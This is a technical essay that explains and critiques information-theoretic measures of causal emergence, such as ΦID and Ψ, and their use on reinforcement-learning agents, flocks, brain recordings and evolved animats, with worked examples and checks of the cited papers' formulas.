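Stored information keeps its form, and transferred information moves from one part to the other. Copying turns one part's information into information that both parts share, while erasure removes shared information from one of them. In upward causation, information that was available from single parts becomes available only from their combination.

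The part-whole score is the sum of the bottom row. In downward causation, the combination of the parts predicts what single parts will do. The last entry in the row is synergy that predicts later synergy, which Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling. So:

part-whole score = downward causation + causal decoupling

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has a causally emergent feature exactly when this sum is above zero. The sum also limits how much unique predictive information any one feature can have.

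Mediano and colleagues found downward causation in breathing and heartbeat recordings from 40 healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Breathing influences heart rate, and a standard measure of information transfer is higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath. When they decomposed that measure, the difference came mainly from breath and heartbeat jointly predicting the next heartbeat. The part that represents pure transfer did not differ significantly between the two directions. "Causation" is a loose term for this result because the study did not intervene on anyone's breathing.

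ΦID has 15 equations for 16 unknowns, so it also needs a redundancy function, extended to cover the present and the future together. *DIPHINE* (2026) presents a way to estimate the 16 pieces with neural networks. However, the number of pieces grows too fast for a full decomposition of a 64-neuron layer to be feasible. PID has 18 pieces for three sources and 166 for four, and ΦID squares those numbers. For larger systems, Rosas and colleagues therefore combine pieces and count as synergy any information that no single part provides. An analyst can set a stricter standard by also excluding information provided by pairs of parts, or by groups of any size she chooses.

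### Three tests for large systems

Even the lumped score is hard to estimate for many parts. Rosas and colleagues offer three quantities that are easier to compute, provided the analyst has a candidate for the emergent feature. Call the feature V. It might be the average activation of a layer, or the centre of a flock. If X₁ to Xₙ are the parts and a prime marks the value one step later, then:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; V′)

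Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V; X′ⱼ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; X′ⱼ) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V; X′ⱼ)

Ψ is how well the feature V predicts its later value V′, minus the sum of how well each part alone predicts V′. That sum includes everything that single parts reveal about V′, and it may count some of it more than once. Anything left after the subtraction must come from the parts in combination, so a positive Ψ is sufficient for V to be causally emergent. It isn't necessary, because the repeated counting can make Ψ negative even when synergy is present.

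Δ applies the same subtraction to the next state of a single part, and a positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. Γ is the most information that the feature V provides about any single part's future. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V predicts its own future but not that of any single part, which is sufficient for causal decoupling.

Computing Ψ for a layer of 64 neurons requires only 65 mutual information terms, each between V′ and one other variable. Ψ is also valid for any redundancy function that has a few basic properties, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

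Ψ compares V with the parts taken one at a time, so it can be positive without the change of weights that a positive EI gap depends on. A positive Ψ does not mean that V predicts better than the complete micro-level state. V is computed from the parts, so by the data-processing inequality the parts together always provide at least as much information as V.

The feature V must depend only on the parts at a single moment, apart from independent noise. Otherwise, Ψ can be positive for a feature that has nothing to do with the network. For example, a wall clock's current reading predicts its next reading much better than any neuron does.

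Rosas and colleagues faced this problem when analysing recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque performing a reaching task. They suspected that the monkey's arm movements were an emergent feature of its brain activity. But the electrodes didn't capture all the relevant activity, so the researchers couldn't treat the wrist's position as a function of the recording. Instead, they trained a decoder to estimate the position from the recording and used its output as V. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds, and was significantly lower for a decoder trained on wrist positions shuffled in time. Someone studying a simulated lander could likewise use a decoder's estimate of the craft's height in place of the true height.

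### Two bits that keep their parity

Two fair bits can take new random values at every step while keeping the same parity, so that they either always match or always differ. Then 00 and 11 each lead to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and 01 and 10 each lead to 01 or 10 with equal probability.

Let V be the parity. It predicts its own next value perfectly, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. Neither bit alone provides any information about the parity, so:

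Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit

The parity also provides no information about either bit's next value, so Γ is zero and the feature is causally decoupled. The pair carries only 1 bit from one step to the next, and causal decoupling accounts for all of it. Rosas and colleagues call such a feature a "statistical ghost" because it persists without any individual part influencing it or being influenced by it.

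The EI gap of the same system is zero. Across the four states, every outcome has an average probability of 1/4, so H(E) is 2 bits. Each row has two equally likely outcomes, so H(E | C) is 1 bit and the micro-level EI is 1 bit. Grouping the states by parity gives two states that each lead to themselves, and the macro-level EI is also 1 bit. (Effectiveness rises from 0.5 to 1, so the system does count as emergent in Causal Emergence 2.0, like the block model.)

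The results differ because the two definitions measure different things. The EI gap compares how much setting the parity at random determines about the next parity with how much setting both bits determines about the next pair of bits. Both amounts are 1 bit, so the gap is zero. The part-whole score measures how much both bits together predict that neither bit predicts alone, which here is 1 bit.

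The same pair shows that the part-whole score, Ψ, depends on the choice of parts. If an analyst describes the four states by the first bit and the parity instead of the two bits, the parity becomes one of the parts, and Ψ falls to 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. EI stays at 1 bit because renaming the states doesn't change the transition probabilities. A hidden layer's Ψ is likewise calculated with its neurons as the parts, and dividing the same activity differently could give a different score.

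The table compares the parity-keeping pair with three other pairs of bits. Mediano and colleagues use the first three rows as examples, and the last adds a case without any interaction. V is always the parity, all values are in bits, the starting bits are fair and independent, and the part-whole score uses MMI:

| What happens at each step | Ψ | Δ | Γ | Part-whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits are random, but the parity stays the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
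| The first bit becomes the old parity, the second is random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The second bit copies the first, the first is random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bits stay as they are | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When the first bit becomes the old parity, the system has 1 bit of synergy. The Ψ of the parity is zero because the new parity is random, but Δ detects the synergy as downward causation. When one bit copies the other, the score is zero because information only moves between parts. The EI gap shows no emergence in any of the four pairs. It is zero for the parity-keeping pair, and every grouping of the states lowers EI in the other three.

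### A positive score without interaction

The most surprising result is in the last row, where two light switches that nobody touches have a part-whole score of 1 bit even though neither affects the other. Their parity stays the same only because each switch stays in the same position.

Each switch provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they provide 2 bits. MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which is 1 bit here, even though the switches hold different bits. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. A redundancy function that accounted for the difference between the bits would give no redundancy, 1 unique bit for each switch, and no synergy.

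Rosas and colleagues' theory doesn't allow that description, though it would seem more natural. A positive Ψ is supposed to guarantee synergy, and the parity of the untouched switches has a Ψ of 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues also propose a direct measure of synergy, the most that any feature can predict about the future while being independent of each individual part. This measure also gives 1 bit for the switches.

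A positive part-whole score therefore doesn't show that the parts interact. This weakens the case for interpreting a high score as a sign of integration, as Pigozzi and Levin do. Mediano and colleagues have another measure that does better on these examples, a revised form of integrated information:

Φᴿ = I(X; X′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; X′ᵢ) + minᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ; X′ⱼ)

Φᴿ starts with what the whole predicts about its own future, subtracts what each part predicts about itself, and adds back the redundancy that was subtracted twice. It is zero for the untouched switches and 1 bit for each of the other three pairs. Because Φᴿ includes transfer between parts as well as synergy, it doesn't measure emergence in Rosas and colleagues' sense. Someone who wants evidence that neurons work together could still report it alongside the score.

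It is less clear how much the choice of redundancy function matters in practice. Mediano and colleagues computed Φᴿ for 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulations, using both MMI and a function based on how the sources change the surprise of an outcome. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.95, which is reassuring about Φᴿ but doesn't show that the part-whole score is equally stable. *Decomposing past and future* builds ΦID on another redundancy function, based on which possibilities the sources jointly rule out. Mediano and colleagues compare the choice to that of a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend checking whether a finding survives under a different function. For Gaussian variables, many of the proposed functions reduce to MMI, so switching between those would not be an independent check.

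### Double counting

Ψ avoids the choice of redundancy function but handles redundancy badly. Suppose that 64 units all hold the same bit and keep it from one step to the next, and let V be that bit. V predicts itself perfectly, and so does every unit, so:

Ψ = 1 − 64 = −63 bits

Any unit alone is enough to predict V here, so there is no synergy and the correct value is zero. Ψ is far below zero because it subtracts the same bit 64 times. In a layer with some synergy as well as this much redundancy, Ψ would still be negative and the synergy would go unnoticed.

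Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this in stages. Information that all n parts share enters the sum n times, which is n − 1 times too many. The first correction adds the surplus back:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information about V′ that all n parts share)

For the 64 units, this is −63 + 63 × 1 = 0. Later corrections cover information shared by only some of the parts, starting with groups of n − 1 and ending with pairs. After the last correction, the result equals the synergy that Ψ was meant to detect. Each correction requires more calculation, and applying all of them to 64 units would involve about 18 quintillion groups, so only the first few are practical for a layer of that size.

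Sas and colleagues tested the correction on a standard simulation of flocking, in which each bird steers towards the flock's centre, aligns with its neighbours and avoids the nearest one. V was the centre of a flock of ten birds. They used MMI and ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of avoidance:

| Avoidance | Behaviour | Average Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The birds circle in a rigid formation | −1.39 | 0.66 |
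| 0.1 | Flocks form and break up | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | The birds move almost at random | 0.34 | Barely changed |

The rigid flock appears to have no emergence without the correction, but all three settings pass the test with it. Sas and colleagues also analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank. Ψ averaged −0.01 before the first correction and 0.98 after it.

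They also report that the rigid flock scores higher than the one that forms and breaks up under the complete correction. It scores slightly lower under the first correction alone, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that corrections beyond the first are negligible. They recommend exploring more settings before drawing firm conclusions.

A bigger concern is that MMI measures shared information by amount and not by content. For ten fish, the first correction adds nine times the information that the least informative fish provides about the school's centre, whether or not the other fish provide the same information. Even fish that ignored each other would provide some, because the centre is the average of their positions. The extreme case is 64 untouched switches, with V as the list of all their positions. Ψ is 64 − 64 = 0, and the first correction raises it to 63 bits.

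Correcting the value therefore requires a baseline from parts that can't have influenced each other. An analyst could build an artificial school by taking each fish from a different recording, or do the same for an agent by taking each neuron's activity from a different episode. Only the amount by which the real system's value exceeds this baseline would count as evidence of coordination.

### Networks that look for emergent features

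Ψ requires a candidate feature, and a hidden layer has no obvious equivalent of a flock's centre. Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas (2023), in *Learning Causally Emergent Representations*, trained neural networks to find one. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, extended the method, which works as follows:

1. One network turns the parts' present states into a feature V.
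2. A second network, called a critic, estimates how much V predicts about its own next value.
3. Further critics, one for each part, estimate how much that part predicts about V's next value.
4. Training adjusts the first network to raise the estimate from step 2 and lower those from step 3, which together amount to raising Ψ.
5. After training, the researchers freeze the first network, retrain the critics and compute Ψ again, with the same first correction that Sas and colleagues use.

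The last step is necessary because the first network can raise Ψ by finding a feature for which the critics underestimate what the parts predict, rather than one that the parts don't predict. McSharry and colleagues reduce this risk by training the critics in advance and updating them five times as often as the first network.

McSharry and colleagues' main test used strings of six bits. The parity of the first five bits and the value of the sixth each had a 0.99 probability of staying the same at each step, and everything else was random. The method found the parity, correctly estimated its true Ψ of 0.92 bits, and did not pick out the sixth bit. When they removed the critics for the parts, so that training rewarded only prediction, the network learned the sixth bit instead of the parity. An ordinary recurrent network trained to predict the next string also learned only the sixth bit. Combining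 this network's hidden state with the emergent feature gave better predictions than either alone.

These results show that training for prediction doesn't automatically produce emergent features, even when they would improve the predictions. It could still produce them in other cases, and a network might well learn to represent the parity if its task required it.

McSharry and colleagues then trained another network to find a second feature, independent of the first. It found a feature they hadn't planned, whether the parity and the sixth bit match, with a Ψ of about 0.86 bits. They present this as evidence that the method can reveal new aspects of a system, but the feature is another case of emergence without interaction. The parity and the sixth bit persist separately, like the two untouched switches, so their relationship does too.

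The method also found features that passed the final check in three kinds of brain recording. The corrected values were 1.2 for electrodes on a macaque's brain, 2.6 for magnetic recordings from people and 3.3 for human brain scans. These numbers are less certain than those for the bit strings because nobody knows the true values. The critics estimate a lower bound on mutual information, and underestimating what the parts predict makes Ψ too high. Small errors can add up across 64 electrodes or 100 brain regions. McSharry and colleagues tried estimating an upper bound for the parts instead, but found it less effective for training.

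A standard network trained to predict the brain scans had a corrected Ψ of −28, but it may still have learned an emergent feature. The first correction restores only the information that all 100 regions share, so redundancy within smaller groups could still be hiding some synergy. McSharry and colleagues' conclusion that the network didn't learn an emergent feature is therefore too strong.

### Observed and imposed distributions

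All of these measures depend on how often each state occurs in the data, so Hoel's objection to observed frequencies applies to the pair of bits that keeps its parity. If the bits match at the start, they will always match. The parity never varies within a single long recording, so I(V; V′) and Ψ are both zero, even though the same mechanism gave 1 bit when the starting state was random.

Rosas and colleagues object to Hoel's equal weighting because it includes transitions that the system may never make. They think this matters most when a system has several attractors and settles into one of them.

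Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* that ΦID doesn't require observed data and accepts any joint distribution of present and future states. If the transition probabilities are those that interventions would produce, and the system meets standard conditions for causal models, the pieces of the decomposition have a causal meaning in Pearl's sense. Rosas and colleagues add that interventions and observations give similar results when researchers have measured every relevant variable, but can differ radically when they haven't. A recording of a feed-forward policy's activations is such a case, because it leaves out the environment. Sas and colleagues are even more cautious, writing that information measures capture "statistical interdependencies rather than causal mechanisms".

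Hoel therefore objects to how researchers usually apply the decomposition, not to the decomposition itself. Restarting the parity-keeping pair many times from random states and pooling the results would recover the full 1 bit. Varying an agent's starting states would also help, but only partly, because after the first step the policy and the environment again determine which activations occur.

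## Turning recorded activations into a score

A complete ΦID is practical only for a system with very few parts, and Pigozzi and Levin's hidden layer has 64 neurons. They therefore reduce the layer to two variables before decomposing anything. Pigozzi and Levin go from a trained policy to a score as follows:

1. Pause training at regular intervals and freeze the policy.
2. Run ten test episodes with different random seeds, recording the 64 activations at every time step.
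3. Adjust each neuron's values so that they follow a normal distribution, then standardise them.
4. Estimate how well each neuron's activation predicts every neuron's activation one step later.
5. Use these estimates to split the neurons into two weakly connected groups.
6. Average the activations in each group.
7. Calculate the ΦID pieces for the two averages.
8. Add downward causation and causal decoupling.
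9. Take the median over the episode.

No step sets the activations to chosen values, so the score depends entirely on the states that the policy reaches by itself. Step 6 is a coarse-graining, but Pigozzi and Levin don't compare effective information (EI) before and after it, so they don't compute an EI gap. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying mechanism is equally complex. Mediano and colleagues explain that a mechanism that connects parts only in pairs can still produce behaviour that involves many parts jointly.

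### Recording the layer

In every policy, a feature extractor turns the environment's state into 64 activations, and a policy head turns those into an action. Pigozzi and Levin wanted a layer that is the same size in every task, with activity that varies enough to be informative and few enough neurons to keep the estimates from becoming too noisy.

It is less clear what they measure in agents with memory. They build these agents by adding a GRU, a common type of recurrent layer, on top of the feature extractor, but they define the recorded activations as the feature extractor's output. Read literally, this means they record the signal before it reaches the memory, so the activations depend only on the current input, as in a feed-forward policy. If they recorded the GRU's output instead, the data also include the internal path from one hidden state to the next.

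Freezing the policy prevents learning during the recording, but the agent can still choose its actions in different ways. Many policies sample actions from learned probabilities during training, and experimenters often switch to the most probable action for tests. Sampling adds noise to the environment and therefore to later activations. Pigozzi and Levin don't report which method they used.

Running ten episodes reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky starts but can't remove an error that affects every episode in the same direction. Slowly changing activations, such as those that reflect a lander's height, can cause this kind of error. A short recording of two slow signals often shows a strong correlation by chance, and chance correlations of either sign inflate the estimate of mutual information. If two unrelated neurons each have a correlation of 0.99 with their own previous value, 300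 time steps provide about as much evidence about their relationship as three independent readings. The size of the error may change with the agent's skill, because a walking robot that falls over immediately leaves a much shorter recording than one that keeps going.

### Making the activations Gaussian

The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its whole probability distribution, which is hard to estimate from one episode. Pigozzi and Levin assume that the activations are jointly Gaussian, which makes the calculation much easier because mutual information then depends only on correlations.

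A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²). If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, learning X reduces the variance of Y from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ². The mutual information is the resulting drop in entropy:

I(X; Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

This is zero for unrelated variables, 0.144 nats for ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats for ρ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Pigozzi and Levin print the formula for mutual information as −(1 − ρ²)/2, without the logarithm. This gives −0.375 for ρ = 0.5 and −0.5 for unrelated variables, but mutual information can't be negative. Their formula for the entropy of a continuous variable also lacks its minus sign. Both errors look like typos, because Pigozzi and Levin cite Adam Barrett's work on Gaussian systems, where the correct formulas are standard. If the first error were also in their code, the code would still rank pairs of neurons in the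 right order, since the printed expression rises with ρ². But ΦID adds and subtracts these values, so the scores would be wrong.

Step 3 is needed because real activations are rarely Gaussian. For each neuron, the rank-normal transform sorts the recorded values and replaces each with the value that a normal distribution has at the same rank. This preserves the order of the values, so it doesn't change the true mutual information between two neurons. Standardising then gives every neuron a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a neuron whose activation barely varies counts as much in the later averages as one whose activation varies widely and determines the action.

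After the transform, 28.53% of the neurons still failed a test of normality, a share that Pigozzi and Levin call a minority. This is surprisingly high, because the transform should make a neuron's values almost perfectly normal if they are all different. Ties are a likely explanation. For example, if a neuron's activation is exactly zero for half of an episode, ranking cannot spread those identical values into a bell curve.

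Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the formula is right either, because the test checks one neuron at a time, while the formula requires the neurons to be jointly Gaussian. In a continuous version of the two bits that keep their parity, two neurons take new random values at each step, but their product keeps its sign. Each neuron looks normal on its own, and neither is correlated with either neuron's next value. The Gaussian formula can detect only synergy that shows up in correlations, so it finds no information here, although the pair has a full bit of causal decoupling.

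### Splitting the layer in two

Step 4 produces a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 mutual information values, one for each pairing of a neuron now with a neuron one step later. Pigozzi and Levin say they prefer ΦID to simpler measures because it covers dependencies across all future time steps, but a lag of one step covers only the next. Mediano and colleagues point out that two successive time points capture everything a system carries forward only if the system is Markovian, and that unobserved variables can make it non-Markovian. A hidden layer recorded without its environment may well be non-Markovian.

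Pigozzi and Levin then look for the minimum-information bipartition, the division into two groups that share the least information. As in Tononi's theory, the purpose is to test a system's integration at its weakest point. Sixty-four neurons can be divided into two groups in about 9 quintillion ways, so Pigozzi and Levin approximate the minimum one with a method from graph theory.

The method treats the neurons as points joined by links, where the strength of a link, wᵢⱼ, is the mutual information between neurons i and j. It gives each neuron a number, vᵢ, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

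Σ wᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons. Giving every neuron the same number would make the sum zero, so the method also requires the numbers to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to 1. Strongly linked neurons then get similar numbers, because a large difference between them would add a lot to the sum. The resulting list of numbers is the Fiedler vector. Neurons with positive numbers form one group and those with negative numbers form the other.

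Suppose four neurons have links of 1 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4, and links of 0.1 between all other pairs. Assigning the neurons ½, ½, −½ and −½, in order, gives a sum of 0.4, the minimum. Separating neurons 1 and 3 from neurons 2 and 4 would give 2.2. The Fiedler vector therefore cuts the four weak links and keeps the two strong ones.

Software computes the Fiedler vector from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative of each link strength elsewhere. The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The computation takes a fraction of a second for 64 neurons.

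The faster method loses some accuracy. It needs one link strength per pair, but neuron i may predict neuron j better or worse than j predicts i, and Pigozzi and Levin don't specify how they combine the two values. Adding up pairwise links also counts shared information repeatedly and misses any synergy across the cut, so the result may not be the true minimum. The groups can also be very unequal in size. If Pigozzi and Levin compute a new split for every episode, the "parts" may be different neurons at different stages of training, which would make changes in the score harder to interpret.

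### What two averages leave out

Averaging each group reduces the number of correlations to estimate. A Gaussian description of 64 neurons and their next values requires 8,128 correlations, far too many to estimate from an episode of a few hundred steps. Two averages and their next values require only six.

However, Pigozzi and Levin score a system with two parts, each the average of a group of neurons. Any synergy among neurons in the same group is lost unless it affects the averages. An average of 32 unrelated neurons has a correlation of only 0.18 with each of them, and so provides 0.016 nats of information about any one. Even more information is lost about neurons with opposite activations, because their squared correlation puts them in the same group, where they cancel out.

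Averaging can also create synergy. Suppose one neuron carries a signal with a correlation of 0.9 between steps, and three others all carry the same random noise, which is new at each step. The first neuron accounts for all of the layer's predictive power, so the layer's part-whole score is zero. Now suppose the neurons are averaged in two groups, one with the signal neuron and a noise neuron, and the other with the remaining two noise neurons. The first average mixes signal and noise, while the second is pure noise. Together, they allow the noise to be subtracted to recover the signal, which cannot be recovered from either average alone. The part-whole score for the two averages is 0.57 nats.

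*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* handles a large system differently. It applies ΦID to neural cellular automata, which are grids of simulated cells that all run the same small neural network. It decomposes every pair of a cell's channels separately and averages the results. For Pigozzi and Levin's layer, this would mean 2,016 decompositions, each with two individual neurons as the parts. This method would miss synergy that needs three or more neurons, but it wouldn't blend signals before measuring them.

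That study also avoids the Gaussian assumption by sorting each channel's values into eight bins. Two channels at two time steps then have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations, so most of them would never occur in a short episode. Another option, the corrected Ψ of Sas and colleagues, keeps all 64 neurons as parts but requires a candidate for the emergent feature.

### From two averages to a score

Let A and B be the two averages, and A′ and B′ their values one step later. Pigozzi and Levin solve a set of linear equations for the ΦID pieces and add the two kinds that make up the part-whole score. They don't name the redundancy function that the equations require. MMI is the likely choice, since Barrett, whose work they cite, proposed it. With MMI, the sum is what both averages together predict minus what the more informative one predicts alone:

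score = I(A, B; A′, B′) − max[ I(A; A′, B′), I(B; A′, B′) ]

The choice of how to measure redundancy across time affects the separate values of downward causation and causal decoupling, but not their sum.

The formula extends to any number of parts. Sixty-four neurons would need only 65 mutual information values, because MMI reduces all the overlaps between groups of neurons to a single maximum. With MMI, the shortage of data is therefore a bigger obstacle than combinatorial complexity, which Pigozzi and Levin give as their reason for splitting the layer.

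Averages that have no effect on each other can still get a positive score, like the two untouched light switches. If A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value, each provides 0.83 nats of information about the next pair and together they provide 1.66 nats, so the score is 0.83 nats. The Fiedler split makes such cases more likely because it is designed to find weakly related groups.

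If the averages change more slowly, so that the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 0.83 to 1.96 nats. An agent that learned to move more smoothly could get a higher score without any change in how its neurons work together. However, Pigozzi and Levin report that their score rarely correlates with autocorrelation during training, which is hard to predict from this formula.

### Three formulas for Φʳ

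Pigozzi and Levin call their score Φʳ, but the same symbol appears with other definitions. In the reinforcement learning paper, it is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling, a definition that they attribute to a 2023 study of brain-injured patients by Luppi and colleagues. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, apply the measure to a simulated chemical soup and print a different formula:

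Φʳ = I(X; X′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; X′)

For two parts, this is synergy minus redundancy, so it can be negative. They also describe Φʳ there as a single ΦID piece, which matches neither formula.

Mediano and colleagues' Φᴿ is a third quantity, which also counts transfer between the parts and upward causation. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* likewise uses Φᴿ for integrated information, not causal emergence.

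The difference matters even for simple systems. The table gives all three quantities, in nats, for five pairs of Gaussian variables. In the first three rows, each variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. The last row is a system from Mediano and colleagues, in which each variable's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both, plus independent noise:

| System | Two-component sum | Formula in the chemical study | Φᴿ |
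|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated variables | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Two variables with a correlation of 0.9 but no effect on each other | 0.83 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Two identical variables | 0 | −0.83 | 0 |
| B copies A with some noise, and A is random | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Each variable depends equally on both | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.30 |

The two-component sum is highest for variables that don't affect each other. Their signals change more slowly than those in the last row, which explains part of the difference in scores, but not all of it. Two unrelated variables that change at the same rate as those in the last row would score 0.21 nats, slightly more than the interacting pair. A positive Φᴿ doesn't prove interaction either, because a common cause can raise it, as in the second row.

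The text of the reinforcement learning paper supports the two-component sum as the intended measure. Pigozzi and Levin label the components inconsistently. They call the whole's information about single parts "downward causation" in the main text and "synergy" in a figure caption, and they call its information about the whole "synergy" in the main text and "causal decoupling" in the caption. Both components are forms of synergy, and the labels cause less trouble than the symbol does because swapping them doesn't change the sum.

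### The median and the number of checkpoints

Pigozzi and Levin compute a trajectory of scores for each episode and take its median, which prevents a few extreme values from dominating. They don't explain how they get a trajectory from one episode. A correlation needs many time steps, so they must either recalculate it in a moving window or calculate each step's contribution to the total. A shorter window would follow changes more closely but give noisier estimates.

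The median may also discard the most interesting moments. In the chemical simulations, Pigozzi and Levin found no overall trend in Φʳ, but most runs had brief spikes more than three standard deviations above the mean. The timing of these spikes was related to how often the soup reproduced its own composition. If a lander's score rose sharply for the few steps it took to correct a dangerous tilt, the episode's median would hardly change.

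Pigozzi and Levin say they summarise a trajectory of scores with seven descriptors, but they list eight: standard deviation, trend, monotonicity, flatness, number of peaks, average distance between peaks, average difference between peaks, and range. Eight is probably correct, because they later compress the descriptors into between two and eight dimensions, and their method can't produce more dimensions than it receives.

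The number of checkpoints is less clear. Pigozzi and Levin report testing the policy every 5,000 steps in runs of a million steps, which makes 200 checkpoints, or 201 with the untrained policy. But their total of 50,400 episodes corresponds to 21 checkpoints in each of the 240 runs, whereas 201 would give 482,400 episodes. An interval of 50,000 steps would give exactly 21 checkpoints, counting the untrained policy, so they may have dropped a zero. Or they may have tested every 5,000 steps and analysed only every tenth checkpoint.

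The checkpoint interval affects how much data Pigozzi and Levin had for predicting an agent's final reward from the first 200,000 steps of training, which contain 41 checkpoints at the shorter interval but only five at the longer one. Anyone reusing the scores should check their published code, PhiRL, for the checkpoint interval, the mutual information formula, the redundancy function and the method of producing a trajectory within an episode.

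## Whether the score follows learning

If training makes the parts of an agent work together, a measure of integration should change as the agent improves. Pigozzi and Levin looked for this link in models of gene networks before they turned to reinforcement learning. Other researchers have looked for it in evolved agents and in networks that forecast time series. Some of these studies measured integrated information and others used a part-whole measure. The two measures can give conflicting results, so the earlier studies support the general idea better than they support any one formula.

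### Evolved agents in a maze

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved simple simulated agents, or "animats", to get as far as possible through a maze of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. An animat has 12 on/off units: six sensors, two motors and four internal units that can serve as memory. While the animat is in a doorway, one sensor shows whether the next door is to the right. The signal disappears when the animat leaves the doorway, so the animat has to remember the signal to use it.

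The researchers ran 64 separate evolutions, each starting with 300 random genomes and lasting 50,000 generations. Each genome specified the connections between an animat's units and the probabilities of their responses. The animats didn't learn during their lives, so all the improvement came from mutation and selection. The best animat reached 88% of the maximum fitness, close to the 93% reached by a controller the researchers wrote by hand.

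Edlund and colleagues took an ancestor of the final population from generation 49,000 of each run and computed its integrated information. They checked all of the roughly 4.2 million ways to divide its twelve units into parts to find the one that loses the least information.

Across the 64 runs, integrated information had a rank correlation of 0.937 with fitness, where 1 would mean that both ranked the runs in the same order. A version that takes less computation, because it treats every unit as a separate part, reached 0.784. Predictive information, which measures only the information the sensors carry about the next motor commands, was less reliable and did not reflect the high fitness of the best run.

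The runs fell into two groups because no animat could exceed 70% of the maximum fitness without using the door signal. A measure that separated two groups of equal size but ordered the animats within each group at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.75. The correlation of 0.937 therefore requires agreement within the groups as well, while the correlation of 0.784 requires almost none.

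Memory made the difference between good and poor animats, but the most integrated part of the network usually consisted of sensors and motors, and it only occasionally included the memory unit. The maze determines the sensors' next values, so some of this integration must pass through the maze.

Edlund and colleagues measured each lineage every 500 generations, but they used only one measurement per run to test significance, because successive points in a lineage are not independent. A trend within one lineage would also be weak evidence because complexity can grow through random drift as well as selection, as *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (2013) points out.

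Pigozzi and Levin object that a single task makes it hard to generalise. Later work on animats varied the task. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014) used a newer version of integrated information and harder environments, in which animats had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Tasks that needed more memory produced higher integrated information. Albantakis and Tononi explain in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015) that highly integrated networks did better than modular or feed-forward ones because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

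This explanation depends on units being scarce. A layer of 64 neurons has more than it needs to balance a pendulum, so there is no similar reason for training to integrate it. Integration also depends on the environment. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), integrated information was significantly lower in animats whose success during evolution didn't depend on interacting with others.

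### An agent with a macro-level peak

The maze study measured each network at one level of description. In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), Albantakis, Massari and colleagues compared two levels in a single animat that catches blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoids blocks of sizes 4 and 5. It makes the right choice 97.7% of the time. At the macro-level, it has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. At the micro-level, it has 72 logic gates, because each hidden unit and motor is a "black box" of 10 to 17 gates.

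The macro-level state of a black box is the state of its one output gate at every fourth tick of the micro-level clock, not an average. Albantakis and colleagues put the animat in one particular state and computed integrated information for the three hidden units and for the 43 gates that make them up. They weighted all possible previous states equally, as Hoel does for EI, and got 0.213 for the units and 0.032 for the gates.

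Both values come from cutting the same connection. At the micro-level, the cut changes only how two gates affect each other. The three hidden units are so closely connected that the cut also weakens constraints involving the other units.

The level of description also affects what counts as a cause of the animat's action. To move left, the animat needs one motor on and the other off. At the micro-level, each motor state has its own immediate cause, but nothing explains why the two occurred together. At the macro-level, the combination has a cause with a strength of 0.35 bits.

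This example shows that a functioning agent can have higher integrated information at the macro-level, but not that learning produces such a peak. Albantakis and colleagues started from a seven-unit network that had evolved for the task, then built the 72-gate version to behave identically. The two catch the same blocks, but in the original network the three hidden units are already the micro-level. An agent's skill therefore doesn't indicate whether it has a macro-level peak, since that can depend entirely on how it was built.

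### Conditioning in gene networks

*Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, 2025) is the most direct source of the idea that causal emergence rises with learning. A gene regulatory network is a set of genes and their products that raise or lower one another's activity. The study applied Pavlovian conditioning to models of these networks, pairing a stimulus that initially has no effect with one that triggers a response, until the first triggers the response by itself.

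Pigozzi and colleagues measured causal emergence before, during and after training in computer models of 29 biological networks and found that training increased it. The networks responded in five ways, which matched biological categories but not the usual classifications of network structure and function.

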